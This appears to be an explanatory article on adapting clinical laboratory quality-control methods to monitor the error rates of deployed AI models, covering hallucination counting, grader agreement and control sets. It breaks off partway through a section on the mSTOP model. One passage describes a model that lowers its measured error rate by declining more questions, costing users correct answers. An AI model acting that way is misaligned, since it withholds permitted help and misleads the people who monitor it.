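# Monitoring the error rate of deployed AI with methods from clinical laboratory quality control

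## How laboratories check their own accuracy, and why this is proposed for AI

Clinical laboratories measure substances and cells in blood, urine and other specimens, and doctors use the results to diagnose and treat patients. Instruments can become less accurate over time, so laboratories test them every day on samples whose values they already know. They also compare their results with those of other laboratories several times a year and undergo inspections. Some laboratory specialists now propose the same routine for artificial intelligence (AI) systems in use. People also act on these systems' answers, which can become less accurate without anyone noticing. The measure to monitor would be the error rate, which is the share of outputs, or of individual claims within outputs, that are wrong under a stated definition.

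### One blood sample

Suppose a clinic sends a blood sample to a hospital laboratory to have its glucose measured. The analyzer measures glucose indirectly. It mixes the sample with a reagent, records a signal such as a change of color, and uses a calibration curve to convert the signal into a concentration. Staff make this curve by running solutions of known concentration and fitting a curve to the resulting signals.

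Before testing patient samples, laboratory staff run control samples, which have known expected values and pass through the machine just as patient samples do. Gruber, Hausch and Mueller (2024), in *Internal Quality Controls in the Medical Laboratory*, recommend controls of at least two concentrations for most tests, one of them close to the level at which a doctor's decision would change. They also recommend that the control material differ from the calibration material, because a control that closely resembles the calibrator can miss a calibration error.

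If the controls fall within limits the laboratory set in advance, staff run the patient's sample and release the result. If not, they measure a fresh control vial in case the old one had spoiled. If that also fails, they stop reporting results, find and fix the fault, and run the controls again. They then work backward through the patient samples measured since the fault began, retesting them and correcting any errors large enough to matter medically.

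Laboratories check the machine because nobody can tell whether a result is right by looking at it. Westgard illustrates this in *QC* with the number 247. A factory inspector can often see that a part is cracked, but a wrong concentration looks the same as a right one. If the 247 came from a control sample that has given values between 240 and 260 many times before, the machine is probably working, and so the patient results from the same run are probably right. The inference from the control to the patient results depends on the control reacting in the machine as patients' blood does.

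### Bias and imprecision

An analyzer's results can be consistently off, or they can scatter. For example, two analyzers might each measure a control sample containing 100 milligrams of glucose per deciliter five times. Analyzer A's results are consistently too high, at 108, 109, 110, 111 and 112. Analyzer B's results scatter around the correct value, at 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110.

Analyzer A has a bias, which here means a consistent deviation from the true value, not social unfairness. Its mean is 110, so its bias is (110 − 100) / 100, or 10%. Its readings are close together, with a standard deviation (SD) of about 1.6. Analyzer B has no bias, since its mean is exactly 100, but it has far more imprecision, the random scatter between repeated measurements of one sample, with an SD of about 7.9. Laboratories often divide the SD by the mean to get the coefficient of variation (CV), which is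 1.4% for A and 7.9% for B.

On analyzer A, a patient whose true fasting glucose is 120 will get a reading of about 132, above the 126 at which doctors diagnose diabetes, and a second test will give about the same result. On analyzer B, a second test would probably give a different number, and the average of several tests would be close to the true value. Repeating a test therefore reveals scatter but neither reveals nor reduces bias. Similarly, asking a language model the same question five times shows whether its answers vary, but a model that gives the same wrong drug dose every time will look dependable.

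### Three layers of checking

Laboratories call their daily testing of control samples internal quality control. It is the only one of the three layers that can stop a bad batch the same morning, before results go out. It is much less effective at detecting an error that was present from the start. Gruber and colleagues describe how a laboratory sets the expected value for a control from its own measurements, taken at least 20 times on different days. If analyzer A read 10% high throughout those days, the laboratory would take 110 as normal for a control whose true value was 100, and every later reading of 110 would pass. The manufacturer's stated value is only a rough guide, and the true value is often unknown. The staff also know which samples are controls, which is one reason Ricós, Fernandez-Calle and colleagues (2022), in *Internal quality control*, insist on an external program as well.

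That external program is usually proficiency testing. An outside body sends the same unknown samples to many laboratories and grades their answers, ideally three or four times a year, according to *Assessment*, a World Health Organization handbook chapter. Analyzer A would stand out among laboratories that report 100. But the grades arrive long after the patients' results have gone out, and the test mostly covers the measurement. A nurse who puts the wrong name on a tube, or a clerk who copies a result into the wrong record, can do great harm even in a laboratory with perfect proficiency scores.

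Accreditation covers more of the work around the machine. WHO's *Glossary and acronyms* (2009) defines it as formal recognition by an authoritative body that an organization is competent to carry out specific tasks. Inspectors visit, read the records and watch people work. They can see how staff label tubes and whether anyone acted on last month's failed control, but they cannot know whether this morning's reagent has deteriorated. On-site evaluation is also probably the most costly form of outside assessment, according to WHO.

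### Where the system came from

A control chart plots a quality measure over time, with limits that trigger an alarm. It began in the telephone industry, where the statistician Walter Shewhart drew the first one in 1924. He set out the theory in a 1931 book. Users first learn how much a process varies when it is working normally, then look for a cause only when a result falls outside that range.

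In 1947 Belk and Sunderman sent solutions of nine substances to about 60 American laboratories. Only 35% of the results were satisfactory and 15% were gross errors, according to *External quality control in laboratory medicine. Progresses and future* (Ricós, Fernández-Calle and colleagues, 2022). Three years later two pathologists, Levey and Jennings, introduced control charts to medical laboratories. They measured patients' specimens in duplicate, which worked poorly for tracking the average because every patient is different. Westgard (2011), in *QC Past, Present and Future*, credits Henry and Segalove with solving this problem in 1952 by repeatedly measuring a stable pool of patient material. Laboratories today use Henry and Segalove's version, though it is called the "Levey–Jennings chart".

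US laws on laboratory quality followed scandals. The New Mexico Department of Health's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Act (CLIA)* traces the first, passed in 1967, to overworked staff who misread Pap smears, the screening test for cervical cancer. That law covered only laboratories that took specimens across state lines. From 1987, newspapers and television reported on poor testing and on the many unregulated laboratories, and in 1988 Congress heard from people harmed by faulty tests. On October 31 of that year, Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments, known as CLIA. CDC's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments* explains that they apply to all US facilities that test human specimens to assess health or to diagnose, prevent or treat disease, so a doctor's office with one small analyzer is covered.

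Laboratory testing has improved. The New Mexico Department of Health reports that inspectors found about 40% fewer deficiencies in their second round of CLIA surveys than in their first. In a Spanish proficiency program that Ricós and colleagues describe, 90% of participants met the accuracy targets for biochemistry in 2018. However, these comparisons over time don't isolate the effect of quality control, because the machines also improved over the same decades. In *Internal quality control and external quality assurance*, Plebani (2022) attributes the fall in measurement errors to quality control, automation and better methods, but asks whether some laboratories continue quality control "by tradition".

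Quality control is also expensive, and many laboratories follow it loosely. Gruber and colleagues cite estimates that up to 35% of all measurements are control measurements, while fewer than 1% of runs fail. In their view, many laboratories still lack a scientifically sound control plan. Proposals to use the clinical laboratory as a model for AI therefore rely on the textbook version of quality control rather than on what many laboratories do.

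### Why an AI model's accuracy can change

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, whose values are learned from example data. Deploying a model means putting it to use. A hospital may use one model to write up consultations and another to flag patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A company may use a general language model, which generates text in reply to text, to answer customers in its service chat. Users interact with the model together with the software around it, including its standing instructions and any documents it can search.

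Readings from the AutoAnalyzer, which automated blood chemistry in the 1960s, could drift within an hour because the pump wore down the tubing. An AI model's parameters stay the same until someone changes them, so its accuracy changes for other reasons. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) distinguishes two. The first is that the supplier may update the model or its safety mechanisms, after which the same question can get a different answer. The second is that the model stays the same but the laboratory buys a new analyzer, changes its report format or starts to serve different patients, so earlier tests no longer reflect the work the model is doing. This second cause also applies outside medicine. For example, a model that answered tax questions correctly in December may be wrong in January because the law has changed.

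Both kinds of change are usually called drift. A customer can sometimes ask a supplier to keep a version fixed, but neither of them can stop the patients or the tax code from changing.

Drift is more of a worry because a language model's errors are hard to see. When ordinary software fails, the user sees that a page does not load or a field stays empty. A language model produces text by choosing likely continuations, whether or not the result is true. A wrong answer has the same tone and layout as a right one, and no error message appears because the program has run normally. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. A reader who already knows the answer will catch one, but people mostly ask because they do not know the answer.

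### The proposal and its authors

Caitlin Raymond, an assistant professor of pathology and laboratory medicine at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argues in the magazine article *Who's Running QC on Artificial Intelligence?* (April 2026) that hospitals misclassify clinical AI tools. They treat such a tool as an information technology project, much like a new module for the electronic medical record. But a medical record stores and retrieves information, whereas an AI tool's output is a claim about a patient, for instance that this person is at high risk. Diagnostic tests also produce claims about patients, and medicine already has rules for them. Laboratory staff validate an analyzer before using it for patient results, run controls every morning, and take the machine out of service when it behaves oddly until they understand why.

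According to Raymond, most health systems have nothing like this for AI. It is often unclear who validated a tool, who monitors it and how often, what result would lead to its removal from service, and whether the vendor, the hospital or the doctor is responsible for a failure.

Raymond concedes one important difference between analyzers and AI systems. A faulty analyzer returns a number, which a doctor can question, check by repeating the test, or compare with the patient's condition. An AI system can return confident, well-organized text that is harder to challenge and may persuade because it is so coherent. Raymond considers this a reason for closer oversight.

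The exception is reasonable but slightly too broad. Westgard's 247 shows that a wrong number also gives no sign of being wrong. But a number can be checked in seconds against the normal range printed beside it, last month's value for the same patient, or the result from a second machine down the hall. A page of text may contain thirty claims, and checking them means going back to the sources one by one, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. Raymond's argument therefore fits some tools better than others. A sepsis alert gives one output of a fixed kind, and the hospital later learns whether the patient had sepsis. Laboratory testing has no close equivalent to a tool that writes discharge summaries, and it is unclear what would count as one "result" from such a tool.

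In July 2026 the Association for Diagnostics and Laboratory Medicine (ADLM), a professional society, made a broader case in its policy report *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine*, which covers AI throughout health care. ADLM argues that regulators and hospitals have tended to evaluate a device once and expect it to keep performing, but an AI system's performance depends on data that differ between hospitals and change over time. It adds that responsibility for these systems is scattered among IT departments, research groups and vendors. Laboratories already validate, monitor, document and investigate routinely, so ADLM argues that policymakers should build on that system rather than invent a new one.

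The report's eleven recommendations include independent validation before use, continuous monitoring afterward, named people who are accountable, and outside assessment programs modeled on proficiency testing. ADLM would match oversight to risk, with light oversight for scheduling software and heavy oversight for anything that influences diagnosis or triage.

Both documents argue from professional experience. Neither reports a trial in which a hospital ran laboratory-style controls on an AI system and caught errors that it would otherwise have missed. Both also come from the profession that would gain work from the proposal. Raymond asks only that laboratory specialists be included, and says outright that pathologists need not govern all clinical AI. ADLM wants a "central role" for laboratories and wants payers to cover the cost of governing AI, though it grants that no single discipline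 has all the expertise. This interest does not make the argument wrong, since laboratory specialists have run such a system for seventy years and know it best, but their confidence is weaker evidence than a test would be. Existing research cannot yet replace that test. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad reviewed work on AI in clinical chemistry published up to August 2026 and found mostly retrospective or internally validated studies, with few that followed a system in routine use. ADLM's last recommendation is to fund such studies.

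## Deciding what counts as an error and how many are tolerable

Repeated measurements of one blood sample rarely agree exactly, so a laboratory has to decide how large an error matters before it starts monitoring. It sets a total allowable error, which is the largest acceptable deviation of a result from the true value. This limit covers bias and imprecision together, because the doctor sees a single number and only its total error affects the patient. Anyone who monitors an AI system also needs a limit, but first has to decide what counts as an error.

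### How laboratories set their limits

Gruber and colleagues describe the total allowable error as the largest error that would not affect a medical decision. There are no generally accepted values. The laboratory director sets a limit for each test, and should consult the doctors who use the results.

The best evidence for a limit would come from comparing the health of patients whose doctors relied on more accurate and less accurate tests. Jones, Bell and colleagues, in *Applying the Milan models to setting analytical performance specifications*, consider such studies extremely difficult. Researchers can instead model the effect of errors on health, or ask doctors how they would act on different results. But doctors may misjudge how precise a test is. In one study that Jones and colleagues cite, doctors often judged changes in HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, to be clinically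 important when they were within the test's random variation.

A second approach uses biological variation. Levels of most substances fluctuate within a person, and measuring them much more precisely than they fluctuate has little benefit. For example, triglycerides, a type of blood fat, vary by about 19.7% within one person, while laboratories across one country had an imprecision below 3.5%. Independent sources of variation combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total is √(19.7² + 3.5²), or about 20.0%, and a perfect analyzer would reduce it only to 19.7%.

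The third approach is to base the limit on what current methods can achieve. Laboratories often have to fall back on this. For example, sodium levels vary so little within a person that routine analyzers generally can't meet even the loosest limit based on biological variation.

Regulators face the same compromise. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that administers CLIA, recently revised its limits for grading proficiency tests. According to its *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022), CMS had data on biological variation for 53 substances. It proposed limits at least as strict as the biological goal for 34 of them and looser limits for the other 19 because existing methods could not be expected to meet the goal.

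CMS tightened the limit for glucose from 10% to 8%. CMS's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing* (2024) gives the full limit as 8% or 6 milligrams per deciliter, whichever is greater, so the fixed amount applies to concentrations below 75 milligrams per deciliter. Laboratories and testing programs had to start using the new limits on January 1, 2025, according to the State Hygienic Laboratory's *CMS-3355-F Final Rule* (2024).

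An error within the 8% limit can still change a diagnosis. If a patient's true fasting glucose is 120 mg/dL, a reading of 129 is within the limit but above the diabetes threshold of 126. CMS intends its limits only for grading proficiency tests and tells laboratories not to use them as their own performance specifications.

### The sigma metric

The sigma metric compares an instrument's performance with the limit:

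sigma = (allowable error − |bias|) / CV

All three quantities are percentages, and |bias| is the absolute value of the bias. A glucose analyzer with a bias of 1%, a CV of 1.75% and an allowable error of 8% has a sigma of (8 − 1) / 1.75, or 4. If the analyzer reads 1% high on average, random scatter would have to add another 7 percentage points, or four standard deviations, for a result to reach the upper limit.

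If the results follow a normal distribution, about 32 in a million will exceed the limit. At a sigma of 3, the figure is about 1,350 in a million. If a faulty reagent raises this analyzer's bias to 4.5%, its sigma falls to 2 and about 2.3% of results exceed the limit. Laboratories therefore need to run controls more often on tests with a low sigma.

Both analyzers in the earlier example would fail. Analyzer A has a bias of 10%, so its average result is outside the limit and its sigma is about −1.4. Analyzer B has no bias, but its CV of 7.9% gives it a sigma of about 1, and nearly a third of its results would fall outside the limit.

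A sigma value means little unless the reader knows the allowable error. The analyzer with a sigma of 4 would have scored 5.1 under the old 10% limit, with no change in its performance. *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories* (Giannoli, Albarede and colleagues, 2021) warns that the choice of limit can alter sigma considerably, and adds that specialists still disagree about how the formula should treat bias.

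### Why this does not carry over directly

When an AI's output is a number, such as a drug dose, a hospital could allow a deviation of, say, 5% and work out a sigma as it would for glucose. But language models mostly write claims, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". If the patient is allergic to sulfa drugs instead, the error can't be expressed as a percentage.

Laboratories also run tests with right-or-wrong results, for which the goal is a minimum percentage of correct answers. CMS requires 100% accuracy in proficiency tests of ABO blood group, where a mistake can kill a transfusion patient, but only 80% for identifying particular antibodies. Even the 100% requirement is less demanding than it sounds, because a round of CLIA testing usually has five samples, and a laboratory that gets 2% of samples wrong would get all five right about 90% of the time.

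Claims have no measurable distance from the truth, so there is also less warning of trouble. If the glucose analyzer's bias grew from 1% to 3%, staff could see the change on the controls while nearly all patient results were still acceptable. A correct claim looks the same whether the model would produce it every time or only six times in ten. The laboratory can also estimate an error rate of 32 in a million from a few dozen measurements, because it assumes a particular distribution. For claims, someone has to find and count the wrong ones, which takes large samples when errors are rare.

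### Claims, answers and tasks

Suppose a language model writes answers that each contain 20 factual claims, and 2% of the claims are wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 claims in an answer are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about 33% of answers contain at least one error. To get that down to 5%, the supplier would have to reduce the share of wrong claims to about 0.26%.

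Errors are often not independent. A model that misreads a patient's age may also get the dose and the risk estimate wrong. If the 40 wrong claims in the 100 answers came four to an answer, only 10 answers would have errors. The number could be as low as 2 or as high as 40, so a hospital that wants to know the error rate per answer has to measure it directly.

The error rate per claim is useful for comparing answers of different lengths, but padding lowers it. If the model doubled the number of claims in every answer by adding obviously true ones, its error rate per claim would halve and readers would be no better off. The rate per answer is closer to a reader's experience, though an answer with one error counts the same as an answer with ten. *Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases* uses the rate per answer, defining its hallucination rate as the share of cases in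 which the response had at least one hallucinated item.

Graders also have to decide where one claim ends and the next begins. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) labels a whole sentence as contradicted or inconclusive if any part of it is, so long sentences are more likely to fail. *Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality* studied AI-written rehabilitation reports. Its reviewers excluded 269 titles and classified 107 of the remaining 1,190 phrases (9.0%) as hallucinations. Including the titles would have lowered the rate to 7.3%.

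Another option is to count tasks that went wrong. In *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, two experts checked a sample of AI summaries of assessment transcripts and found minor inaccuracies in 5.6% and moderate ones in 1.0%. They also reported that 2.7% of summaries contained invented statements that affected the patient's symptom score. The last figure is probably the most useful to a clinic that relies on the score, but it would not help one that uses the summaries for something else.

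It seems better to count errors of each severity separately and give each its own limit, much as CMS has different requirements for glucose and blood groups. A single weighted total would depend heavily on weights that someone has to make up. If a moderate inaccuracy counts as five minor ones, the psychosis summaries score 5.6 points per hundred for minor inaccuracies and 5.0 for moderate ones. If it counts as twenty, the score for moderate ones rises to 20.

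### Unsupported claims, omissions and refusals

Graders usually compare an output with a reference answer, which is an output accepted as correct for that input. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* that this mixes up two definitions of an error, a false claim and a claim that the reference answer does not support. Suppose a model is asked who painted the *Mona Lisa* and answers "Leonardo da Vinci, who died in 1519", and the reference answer is "Leonardo da Vinci". The date is true, but the reference answer does not support it, so the output contains an error only under the second definition.

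This distinction has a large effect in medicine. The reviewers of the rehabilitation reports classified another 19.7% of phrases as deductions. Counting these as errors raises the rate from 9.0% to 28.7%. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, a model inferred from a patient's confusion and history of cirrhosis that the patient had a brain disorder caused by liver disease. The raters labeled this a hallucination because nobody had said it on the call, though they did not judge it inaccurate. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) attributes some of this ambiguity to guidelines that don't specify how much common sense or outside knowledge graders may use.

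What should count as an error depends on how people use the output. In a summary of a medical record, claims that the record doesn't support should count as errors, because a doctor who reads a diagnosis there will assume that a colleague made it. For a general question, the truth of an answer matters more than whether a reference answer supports it, since a short reference answer can't include every true statement.

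A summary can also be true and still dangerous, for example if it leaves out an allergy. The raters of the transfer calls described more omissions than outright inaccuracies. Omissions can't be measured as a share of the model's claims, because the missing facts aren't among them. Graders instead have to list the important facts in the source and count how many the summary leaves out.

Refusals can also make an error rate misleading. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026) classifies a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model presents it as fact, but as an ordinary error if the model hedges or says that it doesn't know. By that standard, a model that declined every question would never hallucinate. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 10 wrong. After an update, it declines 30 of them, including 6 that it used to get wrong. Its error rate on the questions it answers falls from 10% to 5.7%,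 but users lose 24 correct answers. A monitor should therefore report the refusal rate next to the error rate.

Some answers remain in dispute after careful review. For right-or-wrong results in proficiency testing, CMS requires agreement among at least 80% of ten or more referee laboratories, or 80% of all participants, before a program can grade a sample. An AI monitor could also leave disputed answers ungraded, but the remaining questions would then be easier than those in real use. Reporting a range would be more informative. If 3% of answers are clearly wrong and experts dispute another 4%, the error rate is between 3% and 7%.

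### How well experts agree

Suppose two doctors each review the same 100 answers. Each marks 10 as wrong, but only 5 of these are the same. They agree on 90 answers, 5 that both consider wrong and 85 that both consider right. They would agree on about 82 by chance, because both accept most answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible, which here gives (90 − 82) / (100 − 82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

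Recent studies suggest that agreement depends on how much graders have to decide for themselves. The annotators in *Halluscoring 2026* had verified answers and supporting evidence. Those in Valjakka and colleagues' study had short reference answers and could look up the rest. Physicians in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) judged free-text medical answers, and medical professionals in *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026) scored models' responses to altered cancer cases. The reviewers of the rehabilitation reports rated overall quality.

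| What people judged | Kappa | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, against verified answers and evidence | 0.94–0.98 | *Halluscoring 2026* |
| Short factual answers | 0.81 | Valjakka and colleagues |
| Free-text clinical answers | 0.56–0.66 | *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* |
| Responses to altered cancer cases | 0.40–0.72 | *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* |
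| Quality of rehabilitation reports | 0.35 | *Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality* |

The comparison is rough because the tasks and scales differ. The physicians who judged German answers agreed on 80% to 89% of them, which shows how much raw agreement can overstate reliability.

Reviewers can agree on omissions as well as they agree on false statements. In *CARE* (2026), two clinicians marked individual sentences, and their agreement was measured by F1, which is twice the number of sentences both marked, divided by the total number of marks. The two doctors above would score 0.5. The clinicians scored 0.85 and 0.72 for omissions in two sets of medical texts, and between 0.44 and 0.80 for hallucinated sentences, which were rare. Experts in *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients* instead gave each answer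 an overall rating for completeness, and their agreement was only 0.021 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This may partly be because most of the ratings were similar, which lowers such statistics. Still, it seems much better to ask reviewers whether a specific important fact is missing than whether an answer is complete.

Disagreement about what counts as an error limits what monitoring can establish. With the two doctors above, the error rate is 5% if both have to object, 10% if the hospital relies on just one of them, whichever it chooses, and 15% if an objection from either is enough. If the hospital's limit is 8%, the model passes under the first rule and fails under the other two. A limit of 1% would be meaningless until the hospital had clearer definitions or better reference answers.

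Changes are easier to measure than absolute levels. If one doctor applies the same standard every month and the error rate rises from 10% to 20%, something has probably changed, even if the doctor is too strict. But a new reviewer could produce the same rise. Averages can also be more reliable than individual grades. In the study of cancer cases, a judge model (a language model that grades another model's outputs) barely agreed with the human majority on individual responses in one category, with a kappa of 0.07, but its average score of 0.30 was close to the humans' 0.33. This is encouraging for monitoring, though the sample had only 100 responses, and mistakes that cancel out for one model may not cancel out for another.

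Even experts who agree can be wrong. After training, the annotators in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) were about 77% accurate individually and 89% accurate when two of them agreed. Huang and colleagues tested specialists with PhD-level knowledge by hiding claims with known answers among sentences from AI-written research reports in the specialists' fields. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four fifths of those claims contained planted errors, so the specialists must have misjudged between a quarter and a half of the claims with errors. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after four rounds of reviewing evidence from AI agents that disputed existing labels. Judge models don't avoid the problem, because researchers validate them against experts. In 13 studies examined in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), the judge models agreed with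 experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%.

### Monitoring shared capabilities or single tasks

A hospital may use one language model for dozens of tasks, and defining errors and setting limits separately for each would be a lot of work. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes capability-based monitoring instead. The hospital would group tasks by the ability they rely on, such as summarization, translation or extracting data from notes, and monitor each group as a whole.

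In one hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to summarize hospital stays, document clinic visits and write discharge instructions. The model occasionally leaves out information in each task, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern within a single task. When staff combine the omissions from all three, they find that these occur when the input exceeds a certain length. They can then shorten the inputs for all three tasks.

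Kellogg and colleagues also question the assumption that accuracy will inevitably decline. A conventional model that predicts sepsis learns from the records of a particular group of patients, and becomes less accurate as patients and treatments change. A general language model was not trained for one clinical task in one population, so a change in the hospital's patients does not necessarily make it less accurate. This is a good reason not to expect the same steady decline, but it does not show that the model will remain accurate. Kellogg and colleagues expect its behavior to differ unpredictably between populations, and list changes in prompts, medical knowledge and the surrounding software as causes of trouble.

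They argue for grouping tasks using a hypothetical example, and simple arithmetic shows when grouping helps and when it can hide a problem. Suppose each of the three tasks normally produces 10 errors a month. Chance alone typically moves a count of 10 by about 3, and a count of 30 by about 5 or 6. If a shared fault raises every task to 16 errors, each increase could be due to chance, but the combined rise from 30 to 48 is hard to explain that way. If only the discharge instructions get worse, from 10 errors to 20, the change is clear on their own chart but much easier to overlook in the combined count, which rises from 30 to 40.

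Tasks that share a capability can also tolerate different amounts of error. Omitting a drug is worse in instructions that a patient follows at home than in a draft that a doctor will check against the record. Laboratories have the same problem with tests that serve several purposes. Jones and colleagues cite a rapid, approximate cortisol test that helps doctors while they sample blood from the adrenal veins but is too inaccurate to diagnose excess cortisol. They suggest applying the stricter limit where uses can't be clearly separated.

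Kellogg and colleagues accept that some very risky uses, such as models that recommend treatment without a human checking, need their own monitoring. It is probably better to combine tasks when looking for shared faults, but to set limits for each task according to the harm an error could do. High-risk tasks would then also have their own charts.

### Errors outside the measurement

Control samples, like proficiency tests, can't reveal a mislabeled tube. CMS's standards under CLIA reflect this by covering test requests and the submission and handling of specimens separately from the analysis. For laboratories that adopt AI, *Diagnostic quality model (DQM)* (Lennerz, Salgado and colleagues, 2023) similarly divides diagnostic quality into the test, the procedure around it, and the service to doctors and patients, which includes how the report presents the result. An AI tool can improve one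 of these without improving the others.

Errors like the mislabeled tube also occur when people use language models. The user may paste in the wrong patient's notes, or the record may be out of date. Many systems search for documents before the model answers, and this search can return last year's medication list. The model may then summarize the list accurately, with no unsupported claims, and still misinform the doctor about which drugs the patient takes now. A correct answer can also mislead a user who overlooks a qualification in it or reads "consider stopping" as "stop".

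It helps to record where each error arose, because the remedies differ. Kellogg and colleagues suggest that hospitals try changing the prompt or the retrieval database before modifying the model, while problems with human use may call for a better interface or training. They also warn that people who supervise AI may rely on it too much and miss its mistakes.

Suppose the record is wrong in 1% of cases, retrieval fails in 3%, the model makes an error in 2%, and the user misreads the answer in 2%. If these failures are independent, about 8% of cases go wrong somewhere. A test that gives the model the correct documents would show an error rate of 2%, and one that includes retrieval would show about 5%. To find the rest, the hospital would have to follow real cases from the original record to the user's decision.

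## Building a set of test cases with known answers

Following real cases through to the user's decision is slow, so routine checks mostly use cases with known answers. Laboratories use control samples. For AI, staff repeatedly run the deployed system on a control set, a collection of inputs with agreed correct outputs. Both methods can miss faults that affect real samples or real questions.

### What laboratories use

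Manufacturers usually make control material from human or animal blood products. They adjust the concentrations, then freeze or dry the material to keep it stable for months or years. Laboratories try to buy enough of one batch to last a long time, because every new batch needs a new expected value. They use more than one concentration because a fault can affect measurements of high and low concentrations differently.

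The laboratory uses the mean of its first 20 or more measurements as the target and their standard deviation (SD) as the measure of normal scatter. More measurements may add little. *A modified quality control protocol for infectious disease serology* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared limits based on 15 to 100 control results for three blood tests for infections and found no significant difference in the coefficient of variation (CV).

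Gruber and colleagues describe a partial remedy for the bias in a target that a laboratory sets for itself. Laboratories with the same analyzer, reagents and control lot send their results to the manufacturer. If the group is large enough, its mean is a good approximation of the true value, but the mean would not reveal a bias that all the laboratories share.

Giannoli and colleagues recommend shipping controls separately from reagents. If both overheat in the same van, both may spoil, making the control a poor check on the reagent. They also prefer controls from an independent company. An AI control set likewise needs to be independent of the model it tests. If a hospital uses a model to write the reference answers and then tests the same model against them, any mistake the model makes consistently will count as correct.

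### When controls and patient samples disagree

A control sample is commutable if it responds to a change in method in the same way real patient samples do. The processing that makes a control stable can also make it behave differently from fresh blood.

*Failure of internal quality control in detecting significant reagent lot shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a case involving a creatinine test at a hospital in Nanjing. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. In November 2017 a technician started using a new reagent lot without the usual check. The controls passed, but staff noticed that several patients' results did not fit their symptoms or earlier results.

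The laboratory then measured samples from 20 patients with both lots. The new lot gave results that were 34% higher on average, while the two controls moved by only −0.3% and −1.0%. One patient's creatinine rose from 52 to 121 micromoles per liter, from a normal value to one that suggests kidney disease. The controls' concentrations do not explain why they missed the error, because one control had a value of 135 and a patient sample at 132 rose to 237 with the new reagent. Staff found the problem before sending out any reports, and retested 360 patients with the old lot.

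A control can also show a larger difference between machines than patient samples do. *Different Analytical Modes on Automatic Hematology Analyzers for Testing Quality Control Materials* compared controls with patient samples on two blood-count analyzers. One control gave a white cell count of 15.77 on the first machine and 16.77 on the second, a difference of about 6%. Judging by the patient samples, the second machine should have given about 16.00, a difference of 1.5%. A laboratory that relied on this control would have looked for a fault that barely affected patients. The same product behaved like patient blood at its low and medium levels, so a control that is commutable at one level may not be at another.

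Wang and colleagues found that 22 of 88 reagent lot changes moved the control result by more than three standard deviations. They attribute many of the resulting alarms to the controls, but they did not test patient samples, so some of the changes may have affected patients' results too. They propose calculating a new target from the first 15 control results with each new lot. This stops the alarms whether or not patients' results have shifted, so it is safe only if the laboratory has also checked patient samples.

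Outside checks do not remove this risk. The laboratory in *Missed detection of significant positive and negative shifts in gentamicin assay* measured gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys and hearing at high levels. It changed its control targets only if its results in an outside testing program were acceptable. Even so, its controls showed no problem before the reagent's first recall in May 2016.

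Estimates of how often controls and patient samples disagree vary widely. *Commutability limitations influence quality control results with different reagent lots* (2011) examined 1,483 pairings of a control with a reagent lot change. In 40.9% of them, the control's results changed significantly differently from those of patient samples. The figure was still 37.7% when the control had moved by less than one SD, so a steady control was not much assurance that patient results were steady too. *Analysis of short-term variation and long-term drift during reagent kit lot change* (Ambade, Misra and colleagues, 2021) found a significant difference in only 10 of 60 lot changes, and cites another study that found 7.8%. The studies covered different tests and used different numbers of patient samples. A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter, and practically none of the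 changes in Ambade and colleagues' laboratory exceeded its acceptable limits.

The best-supported remedy is to use real patient material. *Commutability of Possible External Quality Assessment Materials for Cardiac Troponin Measurement* tested several materials for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. Frozen pools of leftover patient serum behaved like individual patient samples in every comparison, while the processed material from an outside testing program did so in none. But patient material is scarce, and *Experiences and challenges for EQA providers* points out that severely ill patients can't give large amounts of blood for hundreds of laboratories to test.

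Laboratories therefore often keep the processed controls for daily use and compare a few patient samples whenever they change reagents. Chen and colleagues' laboratory normally measures five samples with the old and new lots and accepts the new lot if at least four agree within a set limit. Ten of the 20 patient samples in their investigation exceeded the limit, so this check would probably have caught the fault if the technician had done it.

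### Two attempts to run controls on medical AI

The AI monitoring method closest to this routine is "scenario-based multi-parametric QC", which Huub van Rossum and colleagues published in June 2026. It monitors mSTOP, a machine learning model that predicts which patients with non-small cell lung cancer will not respond to immunotherapy, so that doctors can change the treatment early. mSTOP appears to be a successor to STOP, which uses blood levels of tumor markers, substances that tumors often release, to identify patients who are not responding after six weeks of treatment. *External validation of a serum tumor marker algorithm* tested STOP on 242 patients.

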